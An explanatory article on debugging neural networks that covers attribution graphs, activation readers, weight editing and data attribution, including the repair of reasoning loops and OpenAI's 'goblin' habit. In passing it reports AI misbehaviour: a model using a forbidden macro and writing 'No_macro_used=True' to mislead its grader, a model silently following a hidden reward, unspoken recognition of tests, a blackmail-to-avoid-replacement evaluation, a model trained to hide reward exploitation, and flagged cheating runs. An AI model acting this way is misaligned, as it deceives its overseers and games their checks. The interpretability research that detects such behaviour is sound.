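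The graphs also leave out how attention patterns form, because they copy those patterns from the model. Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks B as the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that traces attention from a single forward pass, without training a replacement model.

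A graph normally shows only active features, but a fault can depend on an inactive one. In Claude Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default in conversations, and features for familiar names turn them off. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the "can't answer" features may still turn off, and the model makes up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Comparing a good run with a bad one in this way is called delta debugging, and it works better on features than on raw activations.

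The transcoder may also not compute its outputs the way the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the patched copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's nearby effects than for a long chain of them.

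Other researchers can check such results on models with public weights. Anthropic released software for building the graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has published replications by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Readers that write in English

A newer method describes activations in ordinary language instead of producing a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first copy receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them. The second, a shortened copy, is trained to reproduce the activations from that description alone. The closer the match, the higher the first copy's reward. This training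 doesn't require correct descriptions, and nobody knows what those would be. Beforehand, both copies train on text summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading the text would be processing. Without this initial training, some runs ended with the first copy writing garbled text that the second could still decode.

Anthropic used these readers to investigate faults in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the obvious clue in the prompt. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

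In another test, the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The reader's descriptions, which take little effort to produce, suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, and they outweighed the "ends in 92" features from the tool's result.

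System cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a model, now sometimes include this kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, has a section on internal analyses of reckless actions and cover-ups. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss one example from the card, in which the model had to complete a task without using a macro (a stored set of commands). It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the descriptions presented it as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

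The descriptions are often wrong in their details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites how often Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reader was correct when describing text that people can check. Its claims about a text's theme were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a named person or thing and 24% for claims about a specific detail. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens.

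The same critique describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with two readers, one trained normally and the other trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The second reader's claims were false 99.3% of the time, yet reconstructions from its descriptions were almost as good, accounting for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal reader. One likely reason is that both readers quoted the latest token correctly, which alone carries much of the information. Even the normal reader's claims were true only 7.6% of the time, so it was much worse than Anthropic's reader, but the experiment still shows that a good reconstruction is not evidence that the description is true.

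Interventions are better evidence. Claude Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6. They edited a text description of the model's activations to say "mouse", converted it back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

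Training a reader for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so applying the reader to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. A description covers what the activations contain at one point, but not how the network computed them.

### Networks with most connections removed

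OpenAI's experimental weight-sparse transformers, which Leo Gao compared to GPT-1 in ability, are less tangled than ordinary networks because each neuron has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained them by forcing most of the weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes and leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network wasn't duplicating the circuit's work.

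Such a circuit covers a whole task rather than one prompt, and Gao stresses in a summary of the work that the explanation reaches individual neurons. This is closer to reading a function's source code than to logging one run. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, explaining a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

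Besides losing capability, sparse networks are hard to scale. In the abstract of the OpenAI paper, the researchers call it a challenge to keep a network readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial models have billions. To explain an existing model, they have tried training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's, but the results are preliminary.

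Another option is to break an ordinary network's weights into simpler components after training, as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treats finding a readable set of components for ordinary models as an unsolved problem.

### Written reasoning as a trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Engineers can easily read this reasoning, but the model generates it token by token, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that decides the answer. This makes it a less reliable record than the output of a print statement, which copies a value the program is using.

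A model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, along with a suggested final answer. Claude wrote that it had computed the root, and features for the square root of 64 were active. It reached the correct answer whatever the researchers suggested. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily calculate. This time, Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value for the cosine that would fit. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Claude's reasoning led to the new answer.

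Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a starker mismatch in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the formula. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, though, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

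The same team ran a larger comparison to see whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. For each transcript, they read the activations at 50 random tokens of the response and separately checked whether the model had written that it suspected a test. The activation readings pointed to such a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In a control set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the same method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

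Nobody can check these readings against what the model represents, but they moved in the expected direction. When the team rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the level of suspicion in the readings stayed the same or fell. The comparison also doesn't show that the suspicion changed any answers, so it measures what the written reasoning omits, not how often that reasoning misstates the cause of an answer.

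The written text did better in one evaluation, which tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the reader detected that suspicion, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Written reasoning can also be part of the computation, because each token becomes input for the next forward pass. If a model writes a wrong figure halfway through and then uses it, an engineer can often find the mistake by reading the text. But a text that never mentions the test, the reward or the hint is only weak evidence that they played no part.

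### Full reconstruction or useful clues

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. Some want to reverse-engineer the whole network, as volunteers did with *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. The sparse-weight work shares this goal and describes it as "a very ambitious bet", with a long way to go before anyone fully understands the most powerful models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) take the opposing view in a commentary titled *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*.

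The Russian replies suggest that tools can be useful without reconstructing a network's full computation. Engineers used a rough description of some activations to find the bad training data, without working out how the network chose a language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested AI agents on a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored and to hide this. Agents with a reader and the ability to talk to the model could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, but feature dictionaries did not reliably help them. Full reconstruction still looks remote. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

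The case for seeking a fuller reconstruction is strongest for faults that nobody has noticed. The Russian replies were obvious to anyone who saw them, and the agents knew they were auditing a model for hidden problems. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about the cosine problem before they looked inside the model. If a model misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger, investigators may have no bad transcript to start from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to describe such a trigger, in which case a reader built from a copy of that model could miss it too.

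## Can a fault be located in the weights and repaired there?

A programmer who knows which line causes a failure can change that line. The equivalent for a network is a weight edit, a change computed and written directly into the weights, without training. It seems to require localisation first, which means finding the part of the network that causes the behaviour. Researchers began by editing single facts in the early 2020s. Since November 2026, several teams have used AI models to do both the localisation and the editing.

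### Rewriting a fact

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for the place in the network that supplies this answer. They first ran the model normally and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the recorded activations at one token and one layer.

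If the probability of "Seattle" is 90% in the normal run, 10% with the noise and 60% after the pasting, the pasted activations carry much of what the model needs for its answer. Meng and colleagues repeated the pasting for every token and layer, over many facts. The recoveries clustered in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

To edit a fact, they treated one of these layers as a lookup table. The first half of an MLP layer turns its input into a list of neuron activations, the key *k*. The second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, *W*, and the result, *Wk*, is the value that the layer adds to the activations passing through. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the layer has to turn the key for "Space Needle" into a new value *v* that leads the model to say "Paris". The researchers found *v* by gradient descent on the value alone, without touching the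 weights, and then computed the new matrix in one step:

*W*′ = *W* + *d*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *d* = (*v* − *Wk*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the target value and the layer's current output, so *d* is the direction in which the output has to move. *C* records how strongly, and in what combinations, ordinary text activates the neurons in the key. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, puts most of the change on neurons that other text rarely activates. The division scales the change so that the key *k* gives exactly *v*. This kind of update is called rank-one because it is the product of two lists of numbers, one that sets what to add to the output and one that sets when to add it.

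A layer with two weights and one output shows what *C* is for. The weights are 3 and 1, and the key for the fact is (1, 1), so the output is 4, but it should be 6. Without *C*, the formula adds 1 to both weights, which raises the output to 6. But another fact with the key (1, 0) now gives 4 instead of 3. If *C* records that the first neuron's squared activation averages 9 on other text and the second's averages 1, the formula adds 0.2 to the first weight and 1.8 to the second. The output for the edited fact is again 6, and the output for the other fact only moves from 3 to 3.2.

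The method worked well for its intended purpose. Edited models gave the new answer even when questions were reworded, and mostly kept their answers about similar subjects. The same group later extended it to edit thousands of facts at once.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They edited facts at many different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. They could often overwrite a fact just as well at layers where tracing had found little, so the success of the earlier edits doesn't show that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

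This can also happen in ordinary code. The faulty averaging program skips the first reading on line 3. A programmer could leave line 3 alone and change line 5 to `return (total + readings[0]) / len(readings)`. The program would then correctly return 20 for the readings 10, 20 and 30, but the defect would still be there. If somebody later corrected line 3, the program would count the first reading twice. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed at that point, but it does not show that the fault is there.

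Editing a fact also fails to update the facts that follow from it. Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this with *MQuAKE*, a set of questions that each depend on more than one fact. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Models recalled the edited facts accurately but did very badly on the questions that depended on them, probably because the formula changes the output for one key and has no step for finding other facts that should also change.

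A newer case from physics more cleanly separates locating a fault from repairing it, because the researchers tried both on the same fault. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum should not affect the classification, but in this network it cut the share of W-boson jets that passed the selection from 80% to 54%.

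The team replaced the activations of one attention head at a time with those from the clean jet, and found a head that accounted for 58% of the change. That head and two others were picking out very faint neutral particles. The researchers then edited all three so that they no longer responded to the feature for such particles. This removed 89% of the unwanted response, so the fault had been located precisely enough for a targeted edit. But the network's response to real physical changes in a jet also fell, to 78% of its original strength.

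AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 did better without being told where the fault was. They could read and edit the weights, look up the correct prediction for any jet, and query the network up to 50 times. In the median run, the edit removed 95% of the unwanted response and barely affected the response to real changes. None of the agents' edits acted mainly on the head the researchers had found. Most of the agents built a small detector for faint neutral particles in an early layer and used it to hide those particles from the later heads.

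Localisation also became less useful as the network grew. In the medium and large versions, more heads contributed to the response, and editing the heads the team had located left 35% and 58% of it, respectively. The agents' edits still removed at least 90% of the error in both versions, but the remaining error differed by up to a factor of three between runs with the same prompt.

### A model that kept writing "Wait"

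*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), a blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, describes the best-known repair of this kind. The team, which had Astra write a Breakout network, also gave it a faulty language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. When this model reasons through a maths problem, it often repeats itself until it reaches the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer. It scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and 93% of its responses hit the limit.

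Astra could read and change the model's weights in a Python workspace and test the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but it could not train the model. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work, 85 of the first 96 answers hit the limit. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the activations, written by MLP layers 15 and 19.

Each column of an MLP layer's output matrix holds the 1,024 numbers that one neuron adds to the activations when it is active. Astra subtracted the loop direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers, which changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The score on MATH-500 rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. The score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

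The edit did not teach the model any maths. When Kundu repeated the experiment, every answer that the unedited Qwen finished on MATH-500 was correct, so its low score came from the answers it did not finish. The MIT team ran a control on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops. Its score started at 6.8% and never rose above 7.7%, however many practice batches Astra had. The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not have a single local cause that an edit could remove.

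### Other ways to stop the same loop

On this evidence, Astra had found the fault in layers 15 and 19 and repaired it there. The replications make that harder to believe.

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same Qwen model and tests, with 10, 25 or 50 batches of practice problems. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50, so it needed only 10 to pass the MIT result. Astra had needed all 50 and had barely improved the model with 10 or 25. But Claude never removed an internal loop direction. It considered a similar edit and rejected it because the difference in activations between looping and finished answers "mixes loop state with ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty".

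Claude instead changed how the model's output tokens were picked. In nearly all the loops, the model kept writing "Wait" and checking its work again, so Claude made "Wait" less likely and the token that ends the reasoning more likely. It also rescaled all the scores the software uses to pick the next token.

The rescaling affects what the repair proves. The software divides scores by a setting called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and both studies used a temperature of 0.6. In two of the three runs, Claude multiplied every score by 0.6, which has the same effect on the odds as raising the temperature to 1.0. If "Wait" scores 3 and the best alternative scores 1.8, this change makes "Wait" about three times as likely as the alternative, down from about seven times.

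Anyone can change the temperature without editing the weights, so Kundu tested the rescaling alone. It brought the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. The rescaling accounts for about a third of the gain in maths and nearly all the gain in following instructions, and the changes to particular tokens produced the rest. Switching off the reasoning mode is cruder but also has a large effect. With it off, the unedited model hit the limit in none of 256 answers to four easy prompts.

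In the repaired models, the share of answers that ended in a repeating loop fell from about 90% to between 1% and 7%, but 29% to 39% of answers still ran out of tokens. The models had mostly stopped repeating themselves word for word, but they often kept reasoning without reaching an answer.

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the same Qwen model but locked the output stage so that it could not use Claude's approach. They ran three separate searches for an edit that would improve the model's maths. All three produced edits to the last layer, number 23, but the changes were very different.

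| Study | Where the edit acts | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, 50 batches | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 40.2 |
| Kundu, 10 batches | Layers 20 to 23 and output stage | 18.5 million | 44.6 |
| Kundu, 25 batches | Output stage | 8,192 | 48.5 |
| Kundu, 50 batches | Output stage | 6,144 | 51.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, main search | One column in layer 23 | 1,023 | 29.45 |
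| Hu and colleagues, first rerun | Across a matrix in layer 23 | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Hu and colleagues, second rerun | Across a matrix in layer 23 | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

To make the edit that changed 1,023 weights, Astra took the directions in the activations that favour words of doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps") and subtracted those that favour words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then subtracted the resulting direction *u* from what neuron 507 writes. If that neuron's activation is 2, the layer's output changes by −2*u*, which pushes the model away from doubt. This is a rank-one edit like the one for facts, and neuron 507's activation determines whether and how strongly it takes effect.

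Edits in at least three places relieve the same fault. Layers 15 and 19 may well contribute to the loops, but so does every step between those layers and the choice of the word "Wait". The number of changed weights is no guide either, since the smallest edit in Hu and colleagues' set did best and an edit a thousand times larger did worst. Ahmed warns that an agent may use search to find an edit that raises a score, without understanding the network, and some of the edits look like that. In a larger Qwen model with 9 billion weights, Astra switched off one attention head to improve answers to science questions. In a different search, it multiplied the same head's output by 2.5 to improve scientific programming, so the head can hardly be a defect in both cases.

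Searching through many edits can also make a useless one look like a repair. Suppose a model gets half of all problems right, and an agent tries 20 useless edits, each on a fresh batch of 64 problems. The best edit will typically score about 12 percentage points above average by luck alone. The agent therefore needs to retest that edit on problems not used in the search.

Hu and colleagues' results on the 9-billion-weight model show the danger. One edit gained 29.69 points on practice maths problems but lost 0.35 points on held-out ones, where the unedited model already scored 97.70% and had little room to improve. Astra did not keep this edit, and in six of the 16 searches it kept the original weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that also rejected edits, in this case to its own weights. Over eight sessions, it submitted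 three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

### Faults with a known answer

When nobody knows the cause of a loop, it is hard to tell whether an agent has found it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* by planting the faults themselves. They broke image-recognition networks in ways that can happen when engineers move a network from one system to another. In some, the colour channels arrived in the wrong order. In others, a conversion program had flipped a layer's weights or swapped two blocks. Each fault had a known exact or nearly exact repair, so the researchers could score every edit against the healthy network.

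Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks. They left all 21 healthy networks alone, although in most rounds they did not know whether anything was wrong. Success depended on the diagnosis. Agents repaired the network in 115 of the 124 cases where they correctly named the kind of fault and its location, and in none of the cases where the diagnosis was wrong.

The agents could often tell that an intermediate value was wrong, which an engineer looking at a trained network usually can't do. Two of the networks store the average and spread that each layer's activations had during training, so an agent can run some images through the network and look for the first layer whose activations no longer match. These stored values provide the standard that Zeller's procedure needs for each step.

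The agents did much worse on a vision transformer, which stores no such record. They repaired 4 of 12 faulty copies and declared another 4 healthy. When the researchers supplied activation statistics from the intact network, the agents repaired 8 of 12 and missed none. All 12 faults that agents missed in the whole study were in networks without a trustworthy record of this kind.

Sometimes the agents worked out for themselves what the correct weights should look like. The last layer of an object detector adds a constant to the score of each class. Training pushes some of these constants up and others down by amounts that cancel, so if they start near zero, their sum should stay at about zero. The researchers had added 6 to one constant. Two agents found that the constants added up to 6.03, with the whole surplus in that one, and subtracted it.

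Such a check can also go into an ordinary program. After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script that tried the kinds of repair they had learned about. It repaired 30 of 48 networks, while the agents repaired 33. They then invented five new kinds of fault. The agents repaired all 15 networks with these faults and the unchanged script repaired 4, so an agent is useful when nobody has yet thought of the right check. The researchers point out that they chose the new faults because the script didn't cover them, and that adding five more checks would close the gap.

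Both had trouble when a network contained two faults. The agents tended to repair the larger one and attribute the remaining loss to noise or unusual data. In one such combination, the agents missed a single flipped set of weights in every run on the segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image.

These are the most convincing repairs in the literature, but they fixed damage done after successful training rather than faults learned during it. A correct version of the weights had existed, so the repair only had to undo a flip or a swap. A chatbot that flatters its users may never have had a correct version to restore.

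### Which faults suit a direct repair

*WeightBench* covers faults closer to those chatbot developers face. Its 13 repair tasks include reasoning loops, flattery and control networks that fail at simple physical tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when an edit harms other abilities. A 10% loss on a separate test lowers the score by a fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.571 on the nine repair tasks it attempted. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradient descent.

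The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. For half of the benchmark's 42 tasks, the reference solution uses something the agents did not have, such as training on sample prompts. Runs that the automatic audit flagged for possible cheating also count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed them yet. Still, damage to other abilities is a recurring problem. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents changed image classifiers on request, for instance to stop them confusing two classes. Afterwards, the classifiers' accuracy stayed three to four points below that of the unedited networks.

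WeightBench also tested whether agents could recognise repairs that cannot work. Some tasks required knowledge that the model had never learned, while others were difficult but possible. The Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.260. The agents could not tell from the weights whether an ability was blocked, as in Qwen, or missing, as in Gemma.

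An agent can sometimes repair a network that lacks an ability by writing that ability into it. Kundu gave Claude two small control networks that failed every time, one for driving a car up a hill and one for landing a spacecraft. After Claude's best edits, they succeeded in 100% and 85.6% of attempts, respectively. But all ten of Claude's repairs put a textbook control rule into the network, in place of the learned behaviour or alongside it, and none corrected what the network had learned. Similarly, the AI researcher Fazl Barez says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

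The same idea has a more practical use in robots. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) describes a simulated two-armed robot that kept getting stuck in recognisable ways, such as stopping its gripper a few centimetres above a bell it was supposed to press. Claude looked for a pattern in the activations that marked the stuck state, then rewired two neurons that were almost never active so that they would respond to this pattern and lower the gripper. This is like adding an `if` statement to a program, and it leaves in place whatever made the robot stop.

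Three of the five robot repairs worked in new scenes, and each changed about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion weights. The bell repair raised success from 87.3% to 96.7% of 300 scenes. A repair for a robot that missed with a hammer raised success from 56.5% to 70.5%, fixing 41 scenes but breaking 13 that had worked before. The controls were better than in most research of this kind. Equally large random changes to the same neurons did not consistently raise or lower success. A reversed version of the bell edit, which raised the gripper, made the robot hover more often than it had with no edit.

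In the repairs that held up, the same recognisable situation kept producing the same failure, and the right behaviour was either already in the network or simple enough to write down. Loops, stuck robot arms and scrambled weights fit that description, but many unrelated mistakes in algebra do not. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is an even worse candidate for repair. Flattery is harder to classify. Kundu's Claude could identify a flattering model from its weights, but detecting flattery is easier than removing it without also making the model less willing to agree when the user is right.

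When a fault suits a weight edit, localisation is a good way to find places to try the edit. Evidence that the edit works has to come from the model's behaviour, through held-out problems, checks on other abilities, and controls such as a reversed edit. A successful edit repairs only one copy of the weights, so if the training data caused the fault, the next model trained on the same data may well have it again.

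## Can a fault be traced to the training that caused it?

To keep a learned fault out of the next model, engineers have to find the examples or rewards that produced it. Pomerleau traced one fault to the grass beside the road, and Anthropic traced Claude's Russian replies to half-translated training examples. Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour is called data attribution. It can involve a lot of mathematics, but one of the best-documented cases relied mostly on counting words.

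### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming at the time because the words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors.

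A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for an enthusiastic mentor with a playful way of speaking. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response of any other kind. If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

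The prompt explained part of the pattern, but not why the numbers grew from one model to the next. The team suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

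Mentions of goblins also appeared in conversations with users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the team found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as with it. The habit had spread beyond the situation that earned the reward, as the effects of narrow training often do.

Rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them, and some of its answers were then used as fine-tuning examples, which could spread the habit further. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These results are consistent with a feedback loop, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much of GPT-5.5's habit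 came from it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban.

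### How much of this was debugging?

A programmer would recognise most of the search. The team had a symptom they could count and found the conditions under which it was worst. As in delta debugging, they compared cases that differed in little besides those conditions, and they even found something to delete.

But the reward had no faulty line. It was meant to encourage playful language, and a goblin metaphor is playful. No single score would have looked wrong, because the preference for creatures showed up only across many scored outputs.

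The repair also differed from deleting `[1:]`, which fixes the averaging program the next time it runs. Removing a reward does not change a model that has already trained on it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to settle for suppressing the behaviour, which stops it from appearing but leaves what produced it in the network.

A programmer would rerun the program to confirm the diagnosis. The equivalent here would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI doesn't report doing that. Its evidence is strong but circumstantial, and it depended on finding the fault with a text search, which wouldn't work for most faults.

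### Retraining without one example

The ideal test for data attribution is to leave an example out, retrain and see what changes. The chime network is small enough to do this by hand. It follows the rule only if its training includes the parked car with an open door, so the unit is silent in that case because of that example.

A language model has far too many training examples for a separate training run without each one. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training example *z* for an output *q* as

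*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the model's error, and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient that training computes for the example *z*. It has one number per weight, which measures how hard the example pulls on that weight. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average error over the whole training set curves as the weights move. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one example moves them little. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, therefore converts the pull into a movement of the weights. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives the change in the weights after removing one of *N* examples as (1/*N*)*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). The remaining term, ∇*L*(*q*), converts that movement into a change in the error on the output under investigation. A positive score means the output would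 become less likely without the example.

A model with one weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose the weight is the temperature the model always guesses, and the error is half the squared distance from the true reading. Trained on 100 readings that average 20, the model settles on 20. For one of those readings, 30, the gradient is 20 − 30 = −10 and the curvature is 1, so removing it should change the weight by −10/100 = −0.1, to 19.9. Retraining without it gives 19.899. For a new reading of 26, the gradient is 20 − 26 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the reading of 30 will raise the error by −6 × −0.1 = 0.6. The actual rise is 0.61.

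With a billion weights, *H* is a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, and nobody can invert it, so researchers replace it with something cruder. The simplest method that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, GradSim, leaves *H* out and measures how similar the two gradients are. Even then, researchers have to compute a gradient for every training example they want to score.

The formula also assumes that the error forms a smooth bowl with the trained model at the bottom. A neural network's error doesn't form such a bowl, and developers usually stop training before the error has settled. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that in networks the scores instead approximate, roughly, the effect of adjusting the finished model while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. This may differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

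The ideal test is noisy too, because the effect of one example can be lost in the variation between training runs with different random starts. *MAGIC* (2025) avoids this by holding the random start and data order of one run fixed and calculating how an output depends on each example through every step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes *MAGIC*'s predictions of the effect of removing data as nearly perfect, using computation comparable to the training run itself. However, each output needs its own calculation. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that the method is valid only for training recipes in which small changes in the data have small effects on the result.

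### What a high score can mean

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the influence scores that take less computation identify the right examples. They trained small language models with and without every sentence that used a certain grammatical construction, or every sentence that linked the two halves of a fact. Comparing the models showed them which data an ability came from. They then checked whether influence scores for the model trained on all the sentences picked out that data.

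On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but many did not contain the construction or fact in question. The results also varied with the task, model size and method. Tracing facts was already difficult in earlier studies. In one that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another, an ordinary keyword search found texts that state a fact more reliably than influence scores did.

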